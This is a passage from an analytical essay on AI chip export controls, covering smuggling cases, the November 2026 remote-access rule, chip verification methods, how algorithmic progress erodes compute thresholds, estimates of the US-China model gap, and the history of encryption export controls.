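A chip may change hands several times after it leaves the factory. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the final customer, but others go through server makers, a few large distributors and small resellers scattered across many countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" of the intended diversion. They must ask questions if something looks suspicious, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A reseller abroad is liable under American law too, but prosecuting one usually requires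 the reseller's government to cooperate.

American prosecutors have brought several cases, and these are still allegations:

| Case | Allegation |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals shipped Nvidia processors to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025 |
| Super Micro, 2026 | Three men linked to the server maker, including an executive, conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceived inspectors |
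| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | The owner of a Californian server business sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore |

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips over mobile networks, describes the first and third cases and notes that investigators reconstructed them from shipping and payment records months or years later. The first alleged scheme began the same month as the controls and ran for almost three years. By the time of an arrest, the chips may have done much of their useful work.

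Nobody knows how much chip smuggling goes undetected. *5G CATS* cites a report that Nvidia processors worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. If we assume a round $50,000 for each processor and its share of a server, that is 20,000 processors, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about a month. In earlier work for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls.

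*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of a larger sum, $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. The $12 billion should not be added to the smuggling estimates, because a Chinese company could use Megaspeed's chips while they stayed in South-East Asia, which was generally legal until November 2026.

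### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

Renting controlled chips remotely was legal because of how BIS defined an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Few people in 2009 expected rented computers to matter for national security. In the 2020s, the opinion meant that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy an H100 but could rent ten thousand of them from a nearby data centre without one.

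Chinese companies used this route to train models in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. While the Diffusion Rule was neither enforced nor replaced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. This route may well have supplied more computing power than smuggling did, and it was much less risky for everyone involved.

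The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It controls advanced chips according to who will use them, rather than defining the rental of computing power as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country a "significant volume" of computing power. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

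The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so one in Norway needs a licence on the same terms as one in Malaysia. Johnson, however, reports that the restrictions apply to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts serving such customers on a large scale, its owner or operator needs a licence, and those that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case.

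Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP, counted across all data centres that share work over a network. That equals about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. At the speed assumed earlier for GPT-4, 760 H100s would take about two years to do the training that 20,000 could do in a month. The limit allows enough computing for ordinary business and small research projects but not for training a frontier model.

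The second part of the rule targets physical diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so an American cloud company in Johor still has to watch how much it rents to Chinese customers. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The measure is narrower than the Diffusion Rule's caps, but it singles out the five countries and favours American companies operating there.

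The rule has some obvious weaknesses. It depends on what the supplier knows about a customer, and a customer's ownership can be hard to trace. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. China's largest internet companies run these systems and also develop frontier models, and the same chips can be used for both. A data centre that relies on the exemption therefore needs a way to know what its customer is running.

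Politics may matter as much as how the rules are drafted. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an unusual press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, attributed the bureau's own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to AsiaOne, the Treasury Secretary had just said that four agencies wanted Megaspeed on the trade blacklist, while the Commerce Department, which ran the list, did not. President Trump called both views of China "acceptable". Commerce will now decide the licence applications.

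### China's own chips

The remaining leak is China's own chip production. It is the only leak that better enforcement of American rules cannot close, because chips that Chinese companies design and make at home never cross a border. BIS can only slow this production by restricting access to chipmaking machines, memory and foreign factories.

So far, China has had more trouble with the quantity of these chips than with their quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the H200 to be only slightly more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip in their comparison. But they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027, as Nvidia grows faster. Epoch AI's forecast for memory is more favourable to China, with Huawei narrowing Nvidia's lead considerably by 2028. Chinese firms were already making HBM2 and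 had announced HBM3 for 2026.

The scarcity of Chinese chips is an argument against selling H200s to China, because each one adds to a small domestic supply. Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies have less reason to fund Huawei's development if they can buy from Nvidia. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on whether Beijing would let its companies become dependent on American chips again. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any technological gap will last. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and know-how during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. However, a skilled mechanic could memorize the design of a spinning machine and take it across the Atlantic, while an EUV machine is too complex for anyone to memorize. Some supporters of the controls may also want only a delay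 of a few years.

### Proposed repairs

BIS is a small agency with old software, and even the $450 million that the administration has requested for its 2027 budget would not close the gap, in Avellar and Grunewald's view. They look for checks that companies could mostly carry out themselves within about a year, and rate each for effectiveness and intrusiveness:

| Check | Status in 2026 | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
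|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter customer checks | Simpler checks in use | Medium | Low |
| On-site inspection | In use | High | High |
| Recall of random chips | Proposed | High | Fairly high |
| Location check by signal delay | Prototype | High | Low |
| Audit of computing power rented out | Proposed | Medium | Fairly high |

Exporters already check their customers, mostly by collecting documents. Under stricter checks, they would also search company registers and similar records for hidden owners. This costs little and mostly uses public information, but because it happens before the sale, it can't show where a chip goes later.

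Inspectors can find that out by visiting the data centre and comparing serial numbers with the export records. Such inspections are expensive, and the owner has to let strangers see its equipment and inventory. Inspections can also fail, as the Super Micro indictment suggests. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the machines work and that the people showing them around are who they say they are.

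A cheaper variant is to pick a few chips at random and ask the owner to deliver them to an American embassy or consulate within a day or two. If a tenth of a company's chips have gone missing, a request for 30 random ones would include at least one of the missing chips about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). This would add little work for a data centre, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that technicians already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

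Random recalls need a chip registry, a central record of every chip's serial number and owner. Belfield proposed one as the first step towards a treaty on chips, but no such registry exists. BIS has export records, which show what companies shipped but not what each data centre holds today. A registry covering resales abroad would need foreign companies to report to the US government, and their own governments might not allow it. The registry would also show in detail where the world's AI capacity is, which competitors and spies would want to know.

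Location verification avoids some of this. A server at a known place sends a coded message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen, which are about 2,600 kilometres apart, takes at least 26 milliseconds. A faster reply to a server in Singapore is good evidence that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves little, since networks are often slow, but it gives BIS a reason to look more closely.

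Engineers have made a basic location check work on the H100, and Nvidia is developing opt-in software on the same principle, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

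The method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping. A capable state could also interfere with the timing or the servers. The method would be most useful against commercial smugglers, who have less money and expertise and need a steady supply of chips.

Companies that rent out remote access to chips already keep most of the relevant records for billing, including who used how many chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95 percent accuracy, without reading the customer's data. That result comes from ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise theirs. Such monitoring would still let the provider infer something about a customer's business, and an auditor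 working for the US government would learn it too.

Buyers may object even to a check that reveals only a chip's location, because they have to take the manufacturer's word that it does nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back doors, but some researchers have proposed remote shutdown. In one design, a processor would drop to 1 percent of its speed if the authorities did not renew its licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this still needs research and that many states would probably reject it, since whoever controlled the licences could remotely cripple another country's data centres. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled would make the system less threatening, but nobody has yet designed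 such an arrangement in detail.

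## Does limiting chips still limit what AI can do?

A chip control limits how many operations a developer can perform. How good a model those operations produce depends on the developer's algorithms, which have improved so much that the same chips can now train a far better model than they could a few years ago. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

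If this year's methods need half as many operations as last year's to reach a given ability, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute. Export controls on chips restrict only physical compute, so how much they limit AI depends on how fast algorithms improve and who benefits from the improvements.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

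Progress in algorithms is hard to measure over several years because new models soon get nearly everything right on an old test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a number for ability and each test a number for difficulty, and chose the numbers that best fitted the scores. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute as follows:

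ability = k × ln(operations) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra operations, and b rises as algorithms improve. The value of k was estimated by comparing large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama, because models in a family share the same data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

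Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the requirement falls like this:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 20,000 H100s | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 5 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 24 days | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 16 hours | 18 days |

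The times are based on the same assumption as before, that developers get 40 percent of a chip's peak speed. The last column uses 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. That limit looks safe for the first year but useless by the third.

A government could respond by lowering its limit sixfold every year. After three years, though, 64 H100s could reach the limit in about seven months, and Moonshot recommends that many processors for running Kimi K3. A limit that low would affect universities and ordinary companies, and satellites could not find the people breaking it.

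The factor of six is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues get about 9 if they follow the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones. They also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

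Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

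California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose safety duties for frontier models, which they identify using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about fifteen months of progress.

Some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward the model for completing tasks. Kaplan compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, but o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored higher on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability (149 to 137). A regulator who looked only at the first stage of training would have restricted GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

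*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements based on monitoring compute, because they assume that clusters too small to monitor are also too small to matter. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" models may not include the largest. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods cut this by a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. Even if this guess is right, matching Fable 5 would take only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after another year of progress at the same rate.

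Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the disclosure, because a final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's chips. Laboratories also need chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half hours. A shortage of chips may no longer prevent a country from doing one large training run, but it still limits what else the country can do with AI.

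### Why developers with more chips stay ahead

Better algorithms help the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance as its price falls. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money, so the developer who spends most still gets the best one.

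If the leader has R times as much training compute as a follower, both use the same algorithms and neither adds chips, the follower reaches the leader's present ability after ln(R) / ln(6) years. For a tenfold advantage, this takes about fifteen months. The leader also improves during that time, so the gap stays the same. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead indefinitely, but they delay the follower from reaching any particular ability by at most a year or two.

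A lead in AI is worth less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. Where models compete directly, as in trading, even a slight advantage can bring most of the reward. Military planners would probably say the same of cyber operations.

The leaders may also get more from each new algorithm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how many more operations it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the number of operations by less than a factor of ten, and they judged that other published improvements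 would add less than another factor of ten.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformers used in today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The second change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The researchers attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

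This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models tested had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. If it holds, a group with a few hundred chips gains much less from new algorithms than the table above suggests. The result is less reassuring about China, where the leading laboratories have enough chips to benefit from improvements that work best at scale.

DeepSeek used such improvements in DeepSeek-V3, its late-2024 model. Epoch AI reports that the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta had used about 30.84 million on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI also finds that DeepSeek's most useful innovations depended on having a lot of compute, although many people concluded from the model that chips no longer mattered. The H800s were also good chips, so the model is poor evidence of what a company can do without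 good chips.

Developers also need chips to run models for customers, though efficiency gains let them do more with each chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grows 4.6 times a year, while compute capacity grows 2.6 times. Chinese companies used to compete on price. The Center for a New American Security, in a report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), found Chinese models at as little as a seventeenth of the price of American ones. By December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $5.08 for GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $1.01 for OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Scarce chips could explain part of the difference, but GLM-5.4 could also need more steps to finish a task.

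### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ widely. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford University's estimate, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a more recent estimate.

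| Estimate | Period | Chinese models' gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford | Report of April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Previous 12 months | 10 to 15 percent on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| Center for a New American Security | 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 percent |
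| Artificial Analysis | January 2026 | 4 points |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 18 points |

When the best models all score above 90 percent on a test, a difference of three points may represent many months of work. Converting points to months is also difficult. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would equal about seven months. But when it compared open-weight with closed models in the first months of 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and an average delay of only four months.

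Such differences arise partly because developers release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the next better American model, the next worse one, or a smooth curve through all the American models. The first method underestimates the delay and the second overestimates it, so scaling01 prefers the curve.

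The choice of questions matters even more. When developers can see a test's questions, they can tune their models to it, and Chinese models seem to do worse on unpublished tests. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a forum discussion of a US government evaluation from May 2026, one participant thinks that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but adds a less charitable reading, that the US government finds American models best on tests only it can run. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, also found a large gap after it raised the weight of unpublished questions in its index to 60 percent.

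The firm changed its index during 2026, so its figures for January and December are not directly comparable. But some of the increase in the gap is real. Huxiu reports that in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47.

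These estimates fit a gap that narrowed until the summer of 2026 and then widened. In July, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described growing pressure on American policy. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a delay of up to nine months. China Daily's figure of 3 percent is hard to reconcile with the Artificial Analysis scores, which put the best Chinese model about a fifth behind around the start of November.

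Chinese companies have done this with much less compute. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek. By that estimate, DeepSeek has the equivalent of at most 50,000, which could still perform 10²⁶ operations in under a month if they did nothing else. Chinese factories are unlikely to make up the difference soon, because Huawei's production capacity is a few percent of Nvidia's.

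Under the simple formula above, a 36-fold disadvantage should put a company two years behind. If both sides also increase their training compute about fourfold a year, the delay falls to about thirteen months. Both figures are longer than the seven to nine months given by most estimates of the delay. American laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, so their advantage in final training runs is probably smaller than 36-fold. Chinese developers can also learn from American research and from the outputs of American models. A large advantage in chips has therefore produced a fairly modest lead in time.

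### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Measuring what the controls have achieved would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them. Comparing models from before and after the controls works poorly because the rules on sales kept changing and large-scale renting of chips abroad stayed generally legal until November 2026. Chips also last for years, so a laboratory may train a model in 2026 on chips it bought under several different policies.

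Estimates of smuggling in 2024 also vary too widely to settle the matter. If the low estimates are right, smuggling hardly weakened the controls, and a small gap between the two countries' models would mean that Chinese developers need few chips. If the high estimates are right, the same gap could mean that they had plenty of chips.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can also narrow the gap without any change in the supply of chips, and the gap can widen again when American companies make distillation harder. Ahmed names both a crackdown on distillation and export controls as causes of China's difficulties in autumn 2026. Since both were in effect at once, we cannot tell from the wider gap which mattered more.

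The gap may also have widened because the leaders sped up. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had access to the company's internal information for the assessment, but it warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

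This acceleration could itself depend on chips. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent, and that the AI agents' labour used by OpenAI's researchers each day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. A laboratory with more chips can run more of these agents to improve its algorithms. If this continues, a shortage of chips will hold China back more in the next few years than it did when humans carried out all the research, though the evidence for this is only a few months old.

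Chip controls have failed to keep China from building models within about a year of the frontier. They may still have left China several months further behind than it would be with free access to chips.

### Buying time

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the London research institute Chatham House in April 2026, argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It gives three reasons. Demand for chips is so high that smugglers have a strong incentive to supply them. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design. And a country benefits from AI mainly by spreading it through its economy, often using small models that do not need the best chips. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model.

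The argument about algorithms is the strongest of the three, and Kaplan's disclosure has made it stronger since April. The argument about spreading AI through an economy is more doubtful. A country that wants millions of people to use AI agents all day needs many chips, even though small models run on modest hardware. A chip shortage would limit this widespread use most.

Chatham House would add other controls to those on chips. Governments would limit the compute available for training, restrict who may query a model and how much, and have cloud companies check who is using frontier systems. Evading all of these controls would be harder than evading one. But governments can't limit training compute or rely on cloud companies' checks without knowing who has the chips, so they would still need chip controls.

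People can support the controls without expecting them to work forever, because a delay is valuable if people use it well. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the developers with the most compute and to spread later as training gets cheaper. Governments have a limited time in between to learn what the new models can do and prepare. For example, a developer could use its best model to find security flaws in common software, so that engineers can repair them before attackers have a model that can find them too.

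The length of the delay depends on how much the controls reduce a rival's training compute and how fast algorithms improve:

| Reduction in compute | Delay if algorithms improve 4× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 40 months | 31 months | 18 months |

To double the delay, a government has to square the reduction, from tenfold to a hundredfold. Fairly loose controls therefore achieve the first months of delay easily, but each further month takes more enforcement and causes more friction with allies.

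The table may understate the delay, because it assumes that a rival's algorithms improve just as fast with fewer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of AI abilities on the assumption that spending on compute also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, so a chip shortage slows progress both directly and by delaying those discoveries. However, the paper considers a general slowdown in compute growth, and a single country short of chips can still adopt algorithms that others discover and publish.

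Extra months help most where defenders can use them. Engineers can repair software in weeks, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even when the defender has a better model. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of AI abilities that favour attackers before those abilities appear.

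## What happened when governments controlled the export of software?

If controlling chips only delays the spread of AI, a government may try to control software as well. Governments have done this in two well-documented cases. Until 2000 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and in 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict exports of tools for breaking into computers.

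### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War almost all the customers for encryption were governments and armies, so the State Department put it on its Munitions List alongside weapons. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that sellers needed a licence for each export, had to name the final customer, and might wait months for an answer. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equally good product elsewhere.

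In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish their own encryption methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrain the research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The government wanted the kind of power the Department of Energy claimed over nuclear design knowledge, but it got only a voluntary arrangement that let researchers send the NSA their papers for comment.

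Controlling products worked better. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to pay to maintain two versions of a program, so many sold the weaker, exportable version everywhere. The export rules therefore also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use.

In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if a product used certain algorithms and keys of no more than 40 bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the work:

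possible keys = 2^(number of bits)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the same report, describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days in January 1996 with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years. But in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in under three days.

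The NSA benefited from encryption being rare as well as weak. Even 40-bit encryption would have troubled the agency if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, which is hard if the message is unreadable.

### PGP and the courts

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for illegal export. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, suggests that the investigation made PGP more popular. By then programmers in several countries had replaced most of the original code.

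The State Department had already let another publisher export a book containing encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program. MIT Press therefore printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995, in a typeface that was easy to scan. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. Diffie and Landau report that the government never challenged the book. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records that prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996.

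Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department said he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and an academic paper, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the rules.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it. Requiring a licence before publication was a "prior restraint", which American courts very rarely allow. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants appeal to a court.

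The court withdrew the ruling later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. In 2003 a judge decided that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would have required a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security could outweigh this protection if the government showed that the harm was real and that its rules would directly reduce it. The judges sent the case back to a lower court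 to consider the government's new export rules.

Neither case settled whether the government could require a licence to publish code, and both would be of limited help to someone who wanted to publish an AI model. The Ninth Circuit expressed no view on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Model weights are at least as hard for a person to read, so a court could protect the code that trains a model and still let the government restrict the weights.

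### The end of the key-length limits

As people began to shop and bank online, the government looked for compromises that would keep messages readable to the authorities. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit encryption system designed to let officials get the keys, but few people adopted it. From 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would also give officials a way to get the keys. In September 1998 the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products more generally, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

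American officials also tried to get other countries to restrict encryption exports. In 1998 they persuaded the Wassenaar members to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member could still decide what to license, and European governments became less cooperative after reports that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting commercial communications.

In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the Clinton administration announced that it would loosen them itself. Under the rules of January 2000, key length hardly mattered. Companies could export retail products after a single review, and people who published open-source code only had to notify the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that officials could still review sales of strong encryption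 to foreign governments and military organisations. Such sales have an identifiable seller and buyer, so they are much easier to control than a free program on a website.

### Did the encryption controls work?

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software. There is good evidence that foreign encryption products were available. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found 17 months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms. Hoffman and colleagues also cite an account of Brokat, a German company that won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers had.

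*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) concludes from the 1999 survey that the restrictions did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. But the 1999 survey counted products, while an intelligence agency cares how many people encrypt their messages. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, also partly funded the survey.

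The National Research Council judged in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption considerably. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. Anyone who looked could find a separate encryption program, but most people used whatever came with their email or word processor.

Diffie and Landau give the controls even more credit, though both opposed them and Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography. They write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. On this view, a policy that many people remember as a failure gave intelligence agencies decades of easier access to foreign communications.

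It is hard to tell how much of this the controls achieved, because few civilians wanted encryption for most of those forty years. The National Research Council points out that Americans, who could legally use strong encryption at home, mostly didn't use it either. That comparison is imperfect because the export rules had also made American products weaker.

The controls clearly did not stop the most important targets from using strong encryption. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which the National Research Council considered practically unbreakable. The controls did delay encryption for people who would not make an effort to get it. This helped an agency that collected messages in bulk, but would not have helped against a terrorist group that needed only a single copy of a program. Controls on AI software could similarly slow AI adoption by a rival country's businesses while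 doing little to stop a small group determined to get a particular model.

### The Wassenaar entry for intrusion software

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments had been using Western surveillance technology, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts. Companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam sold spyware that let police and intelligence services secretly read what was on a person's phone or computer. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added a category for "intrusion software" to their common control list.

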